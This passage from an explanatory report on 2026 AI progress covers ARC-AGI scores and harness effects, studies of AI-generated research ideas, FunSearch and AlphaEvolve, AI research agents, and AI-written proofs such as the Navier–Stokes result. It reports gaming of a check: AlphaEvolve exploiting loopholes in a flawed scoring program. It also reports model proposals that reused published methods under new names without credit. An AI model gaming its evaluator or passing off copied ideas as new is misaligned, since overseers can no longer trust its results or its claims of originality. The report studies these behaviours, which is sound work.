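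Its evidence is a remark by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle written in digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. So the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. The remark does not show how much the model practised or how much this raised its score.

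Small specialised models are better evidence of what practice can achieve. In September 2026, the technology company Cognizant described a network with 75 million weights that had trained only on ARC puzzles, with no internet text. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). A good score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require general intelligence, though ARC-AGI-2 is clearly harder to pass this way.

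Search without any learning from text can also solve some puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that looks for a short set of rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24% with a model of 4 billion weights trained on artificially generated puzzles. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.53%.

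None of these systems scores close to 92.5%, but the leading developers have the resources for far more practice and search. So although the rise on ARC-AGI-2 is real, it can't show whether models got better at learning new rules or knew more kinds of rule in advance.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The only instructions a model gets are that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply with a move. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to learn what each shape does by playing. The first level is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels.

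The designers tried to make practice less useful. They avoided making games that resembled existing video games and rejected any game too similar to another in the set. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the designers made the others harder and different in kind. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55 for its competition.

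A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people:

score for a level = (human moves / model's moves)²

If the human standard is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. A model could earn that by finishing only the first level of every five-level game in about 3.7 times as many moves as the human standard. The squared formula exaggerates how poor such play is, but the unfinished levels lower the score more. Even at human speed, finishing only the first level of each game would earn less than 7%.

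The human standard has also changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best of ten players, and the top model scored 0.37%. The revised paper uses a player near the middle of those who completed the level. This leaves out people who gave up, so the standard is still rather better than the average player. The designers included a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level.

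### What the harness lets a model remember

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of this low score on ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move.

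Bigio and Sanders changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because those games are easier and developers can study them. But the same model played the same games in both conditions, so the original harness must have prevented it from showing all it could do.

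ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the 55 semi-private games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

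| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

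Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than on the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected a popular comparison, which it had published itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two months.

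Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the researchers' hand-made strategies did not carry over to unfamiliar games, and Chollet has argued that a general intelligence should not need such help.

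The Provider Adapter is different because it preserves what the model itself has worked out. Human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The 99.9% score is therefore fairer for comparing the model with people, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future general intelligence to pass on the standard harness.

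### Fewer moves at a higher price

Astra, run on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the human standard on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than models even after models learned to finish the games.

This makes blind trial and error an unlikely explanation. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition used more basic exploration. It learned which moves changed the picture and tried those to search for a way to win, and it scored 12.58%. An approach like this wastes many moves, so it could not have matched people under the scoring formula.

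The formula counts only moves in the game, so it does not count any searching a model does before a move. A model can consider a hundred possibilities in its reasoning and then make one move. Astra's notes suggest that it was planning in roughly this way. It used a shorthand it had made up to record positions, rules and unfinished plans, including the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism.

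ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the moving patrols. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened. Together, these programs are a world model in LeCun's sense, since they predict what a move will do. Astra built them for a game whose rules it had to discover. The human testers had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with this run.

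Comparing costs also gives a very different result from comparing the number of moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out computation and money, although he suggested that researchers could add them. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that ARC-AGI systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

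### ARC Prize's verdict

In April 2026, Chollet said that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within five months. In a September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

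ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra learned these games as efficiently as people if we count only moves, but the games cover a tiny share of human skills. They also have fixed goals and always respond to a move in the same way, unlike much of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the whole ARC-AGI series may measure talent for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, the scores below 1% in March were also weak evidence that models lacked general intelligence.

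Practice on similar games remains the hardest explanation for the scores to assess. OpenAI had studied the public games by July, and any developer could have trained a model on thousands of invented games like them. ARC Prize wants its official scores to come from systems that were not specially prepared for the test, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Five AI companies also sponsor ARC Prize's work on ARC-AGI-3, although it has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

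Practice on other games could explain why Astra learns such games quickly. But unless the private games leaked, Astra still had to work out the rules of each one while playing. A system that only recalled stored solutions could not have done this. Under Chollet's measure, heavy practice would count as prior knowledge and lower Astra's measured intelligence, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

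OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model, but ARC Prize does not appear to have published a score for it. ARC Prize says it is considering how its next test could measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Case and Danger already refer to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4.

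## Can models produce ideas that are both new and good?

Models can produce ideas that are both new and good, but the clearest cases come from systems that generate a huge number of suggestions and test each one automatically. When researchers spent weeks carrying out a model's ideas that had no automatic test, the ideas turned out worse than they had seemed beforehand. Nobody knows the answer to a research question in advance, whereas the designers of the ARC-AGI games had already chosen the rules that the model had to find. Someone therefore has to judge whether a research idea is new and good.

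### What counts as a new idea

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to the person who has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas nobody has had before. A pupil is psychologically creative if she notices for herself that adding the odd numbers in order from 1, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, always gives a square number, even though the ancient Greeks knew this.

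Science needs ideas that nobody has had before. But if a model derived a known theorem that wasn't in its training data, that would already count against the claim that it only reproduces text. Confirming such a case is difficult because it requires finding out what the training data contained.

Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a limerick about value-added tax. Exploration is the search for new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a chess player finds a new opening. Transformation changes the rules, so that people can think of things that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found that other geometries were possible.

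The claim that models "only recombine" is therefore compatible with their having new ideas in Boden's sense, and much published research also combines or explores. The claim is most plausible about transformation. Boden also required a creative idea to be valuable, which excludes a random string of letters, however new.

### Variation without evaluation

Richard Sutton accepts that language models can produce new things but doubts that they can identify the good ones, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argues that when a generative model's output is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples it learned to imitate. In his view, the model has no way to evaluate whether output that goes beyond those examples improves on them. When such output answers a factual question, people call it a hallucination.

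Sutton says discovery takes three steps:

- Variation produces different options.
- Evaluation tests them.
- Selective retention keeps the ones that work, so that later attempts can build on them.

Evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generator trained only to imitate has variation but no evaluation, and without evaluation, Sutton says, a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". People can supply the evaluation, for example by choosing the best of several generated images. It can also come from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs correctly.

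His criticism is narrower than it sounds, because he counts several existing systems as "capable of true creativity and true discovery". They include AlphaGo, which plays Go; AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program can check; and Claude Code, a programming assistant built around a language model. He also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is an odd choice because it learned from known structures and predicts a new one without testing a series of candidates, although it does estimate how reliable its prediction is.

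If Claude Code is exempt from the criticism, most other leading systems are too, because developers now train most of their models with automatic checks and let them run programs. But an assistant that can test a program cannot test a theory about the causes of the First World War, so Sutton's argument is more useful for sorting tasks than for sorting systems. If Sutton is right, models will discover things where a reliable test exists and struggle where ideas are hard to judge.

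Language models are trained on many reviews and criticisms, so they might have learned to evaluate ideas by imitating those. Researchers have tested both this ability and the ideas that models produce.

### Experts rate ideas from people and a model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of human and AI research ideas. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research proposal each. Each proposal had to suggest a better way to prompt, or instruct, a language model in one of seven areas, such as mathematics or bias. For each proposal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced another on the same topic.

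The researchers gave the model a lot of help. Their software had it look up related papers, generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, remove near-duplicates, expand the remaining ideas into full proposals and compare these in pairs to find the best. A language model rewrote every proposal, including the human ones, in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at guessing which proposals came from a model.

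Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in every analysis the researchers ran. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher on overall quality (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

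The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea for the study, and on average writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the researchers split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

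Models were even worse judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick the accepted paper from a pair of conference papers 71.4% of the time, but it agreed with the experts about the study's proposals only 53.3% of the time. The other automatic judges did no better than 51.7%. Having one of the researchers choose from the model's proposals by hand seemed to help, with an average overall score of 5.34 instead of 4.85. Only 17 of the 49 proposals chosen this way were also among the model's top-ranked ones. This fits Sutton's view that imitation supplies variation but not evaluation, at least for a model from 2024.

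### What happened when people tried the ideas

A proposal for an experiment can sound exciting and still fail. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) therefore tested proposals from the earlier study by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher received one proposal at random and could not change its central method. The model had written 24 of the proposals and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about their results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

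| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but gives only weak evidence that its ideas were worse than people's.

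The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is the strangest result, because trying an idea cannot make it less new. Stricter reviewers would have lowered the human ideas' novelty scores too, but those scores held steady. The first reviewers, who spent about half an hour on a proposal, may have rated how new it sounded rather than how new it was.

The other scores fell partly because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see that it had barely beaten a simple alternative. The model's proposals also tended to include expensive studies with native speakers or experts. In six projects, the person carrying out the idea replaced such a study with automatic scoring. But when Si and colleagues left out those six projects, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

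Some of the projects were decent, which the averages don't show. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects in full. The model's five had overall scores from 2.3 to 5.0, and the three human ones scored from 3.0 to 5.3. All the ideas were about prompting, and the model's ideas came from one that developers have since replaced several times, so the gap may be a different size today.

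### Disguised copies

Some of the ideas that looked new were not. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to look for plagiarism. Thirty-six were proposals newly generated with the software from the 2024 study. The other 14 were examples that other researchers had already published to show what their systems could do.

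The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents had taken, without credit, either their whole method from one or two earlier papers or a large part of it from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the judgement in 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Some of the other authors had not replied. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

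The 2024 study had showcased one of the copied proposals. The proposal was to measure how certain a language model is of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the replies. Each part of the method matched part of a 2023 paper, but under a different name. For example, the proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the replies are to each other. The 2024 study's reviewers missed the copying, as did the software's own plagiarism check, which removed only about 1% of proposals.

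These copied ideas rather than wording, so ordinary tests for memorised text would miss them. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers and ran 36 of the results through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, which caught none of them.

The 24% figure is hard to interpret because the experts did not examine any human proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent each other's methods, and an expert told to look for plagiarism will find more of it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the supposed source paper lowered the similarity score by two points or more. The model's prompt also included summaries of related papers, so a copied method might have come from the prompt rather than from training. Even so, the renamed parts are hard to explain as coincidence. The study gives good reason to distrust novelty ratings from reviewers who have not searched the literature.

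### Do different models have the same ideas?

Language models repeat themselves a great deal, although variation is supposed to be one of their strengths. Of the 4,000 short ideas Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated per topic in the 2024 study, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid repeating them. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of model proposals and human papers on 12 topics and found that the model's titles covered about three quarters of the spread of the human titles.

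Models from different companies may also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that they often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. In one example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

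Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and got a different result. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also examined the original team's answers from 43 models, where the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So there was one very popular metaphor and many rare ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

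Schaeffer and colleagues also had a more general objection to how the original study measured similarity. The study used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers and compare the lists, and it counted a score above 0.8 as convergence. It compared the results with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score close to zero. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when the ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, though less than the raw scores suggest.

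The same doubt applies to the count of 200 distinct ideas. That count also relied on a threshold of 0.8, though the researchers used a different program and chose the threshold after looking at examples.

Neither study collected metaphors from people. English speakers have compared time to a river for centuries, and many would probably do so again if asked for a metaphor. Each request to a model was also separate, so the model had no record of its earlier answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which means that users can get rarer ideas by asking for them.

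### How a generator and a checker find something new

A system can still work with a repetitive generator and a poor judge of ideas if a program can test every suggestion. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, paired a language model with such a program to improve on a record in mathematics.

The problem resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection with no set has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows how large a collection with no set can be. The largest one mathematicians had found contained 496 cards.

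The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the cards in some order and keeps each card unless it would complete a set. The order decides how large the collection becomes, so they left one function open, which gives each card a priority. FunSearch then repeated the following steps:

1. It shows the language model two earlier versions of the function, in order of score, and asks for a better one.
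2. The model writes a new version.
3. The system runs the program with this version, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise records the size of the collection as its score.
4. It stores the new version, and picks high-scoring versions more often for later prompts.

The system keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't take over. It periodically deletes the programs in the weaker half of these populations and restarts each with a program from a stronger population.

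FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards. Each run typically involved around a million attempts, and only 4 of 140 runs found one. Nobody had known of a collection of that size, so the model cannot have recalled one, and anyone can confirm the result by checking the cards.

This search includes all three of Sutton's steps. The language model supplies variation, the scoring program evaluates it, and the system retains the stored versions. The model's weights never change, so the model itself learns nothing during the search. It was an ordinary code-writing model from before the first reasoning models, close to the kind of generator that Sutton says cannot make discoveries alone.

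People supplied the problem, the scoring program and the outline of the solution. The researchers also used the results in a way the system could not, by reading one of the programs for a related problem and noticing a symmetry they had not known about. They then told the system to search only for symmetrical solutions, and it found better ones.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, extended the method from one function to whole programs and used the company's Gemini models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other work in which a program scores every candidate. The user still has to write that scoring program, provide a first solution and mark which parts the system may change.

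AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Using one fewer multiplication matters because the same method works on blocks of a much bigger matrix.

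Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, tested on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The company also used AlphaEvolve to improve the program that assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, checking the results with a simulation of past workloads. It says this recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide.

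Both the search and the quality of the language model's suggestions contribute to AlphaEvolve's results. Its developers found that results got worse when they removed the store of earlier programs, and also when they used only a smaller language model. These experiments only partly test whether the search would work as well with any source of random changes.

The scoring program has to be right, because the search will find any mistakes in it. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025, they reported that it was good at exploiting loopholes in a carelessly written scoring program. A solution that scores well by using a rounding error is new but not good, and a person had to notice the problem.

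Both systems explore, in Boden's terms. Some of the programs they found may use methods nobody had thought of, but people still set the question and the standard for a good answer. These results are enough to refute the claim that a language model can contribute nothing new to human knowledge. They don't show whether a model could recognise a good idea that would not score well on any existing test.

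### Research without an automatic checker

Most research has no program to score the results, so someone has to decide what evidence would answer a question and when to give up on an approach. Kirgis and colleagues tested this part of research with questions from two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training examples.

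For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It then had to submit a conference paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The agents did the engineering well, which surprised nearly all the colleagues whom Kirgis's team had asked for predictions. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help.

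The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried several signals for unfamiliar data, found none that worked, and concluded that none existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

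Poor evaluation is only part of the explanation. The agents repeatedly had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run a different experiment. They started with varied ideas and received criticism throughout, but they didn't use the criticism to produce better ideas.

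The reviews may be less informative than they look. Since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. The agents listed the fatal objections among many minor ones and gave them all similar weight.

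The agents had six days and the human authors had months, but both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and an extra day didn't fix either paper. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, although a run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 5, and the experiment came before GPT-6 Astra.

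Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. Three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted at ACL, a major conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

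Laboratory science adds a slower kind of test, and disputes about who had the idea. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that the company was crediting its model with a part in a biological discovery. Enzymes are the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

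If the Copenhagen group is right, the system was already known when Claude helped to find it, and Claude may have already encountered it. Claude could still have added something, such as a connection that the group had missed. To find out, someone would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude later proposed.

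## How original are the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026?

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, so they could not have been repeating proofs they had read. Most of the proofs whose ideas experts have traced extend published human methods. Others are so hard to read that nobody can yet say how new their ideas are. These proofs are the hardest recent evidence to reconcile with the claim that models only reproduce patterns, because a program can check whether a proof is valid, which it cannot do for a research proposal.

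### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but a finished proof must have no such gaps or extra assumptions. Lean is a very reliable way to carry out evaluation, one of Sutton's three steps.

The certificate covers only the theorem as written in Lean. Someone still has to check that this theorem matches the question mathematicians were asking. Lean also doesn't check any paper that comes with the code, and it would accept a disguised copy of a published proof just as it would accept a new one.

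Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a paper and its Lean code can differ. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof. The false proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had therefore confirmed the theorem, but not the argument the researchers had supplied, which was still wrong.

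### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (which smooths out motion) and f is any outside force. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It stated the problem in four versions, where proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

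Anyone can make up a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. This proves versions C and D of the problem. Mathematicians are still looking for a breakdown without an outside force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes criteria for the search.

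OpenAI says it set groups of agents to work on all the Clay Institute's open problems on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the institute's problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved an easier problem by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down with no outside force.

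OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex, a programming assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

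### Did the proof draw on unpublished work?

The night before the announcement, New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a related result. He and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Scientific American reported that they had used language models to help them, and had spent about a year on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa before succeeding on 15 August.

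Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full problem. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof and said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

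OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. However, the pair had used OpenAI's products, and the company cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from this use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

This matters to originality because the model contributed only what the proof adds to the material it had. If the agents read the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, they did what any mathematician would do, and the model contributed everything between those papers and the theorem. If the model had also trained on the pair's drafts, the idea that made the approach work for Euler might have come from those drafts. The model would then have contributed only the step from Euler to Navier–Stokes, where viscosity works against a breakdown.

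That would still be a large step. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released a solution to the full problem, so the model could not have copied one from them. The rumour may also have helped, since a team that believes somebody has solved a problem has more reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that, as a result, researchers may wonder whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

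### Code that does not match the paper

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5, so they are weaker. The paper and the code also give different limits for a term involving pressure and reach them by different methods.

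The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say it cannot show that the paper's argument is correct. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If so, when Astra wrote the Lean version, it replaced some of the paper's steps with others that also worked, as it did with the polynomial. This is evidence against simple copying, but the replacements rely on standard inequalities, so they show skill at repairing proofs more than they show new ideas.

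### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed proofs of famous conjectures, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One of these conjectures is a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers.

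Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. If this is right, people had far less chance to steer the work than they did with Navier–Stokes, so the model deserves more of the credit for any new idea.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will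 contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Three more results in late October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first concerns the Kakeya conjecture. Suppose you turn a pencil until it has pointed in every direction, sweeping through as little space as you can. The conjecture implies that the space you need shrinks only very slowly as the pencil gets thinner. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the conjecture for three dimensions in 2025. Another mathematician called their result "once-in-a-century" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

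OpenAI says its model proved a different statement, the local smoothing conjecture, in every dimension, and that the Kakeya conjecture follows from it. The company released the model's output immediately, and in early November experts were only beginning to work out what it meant.

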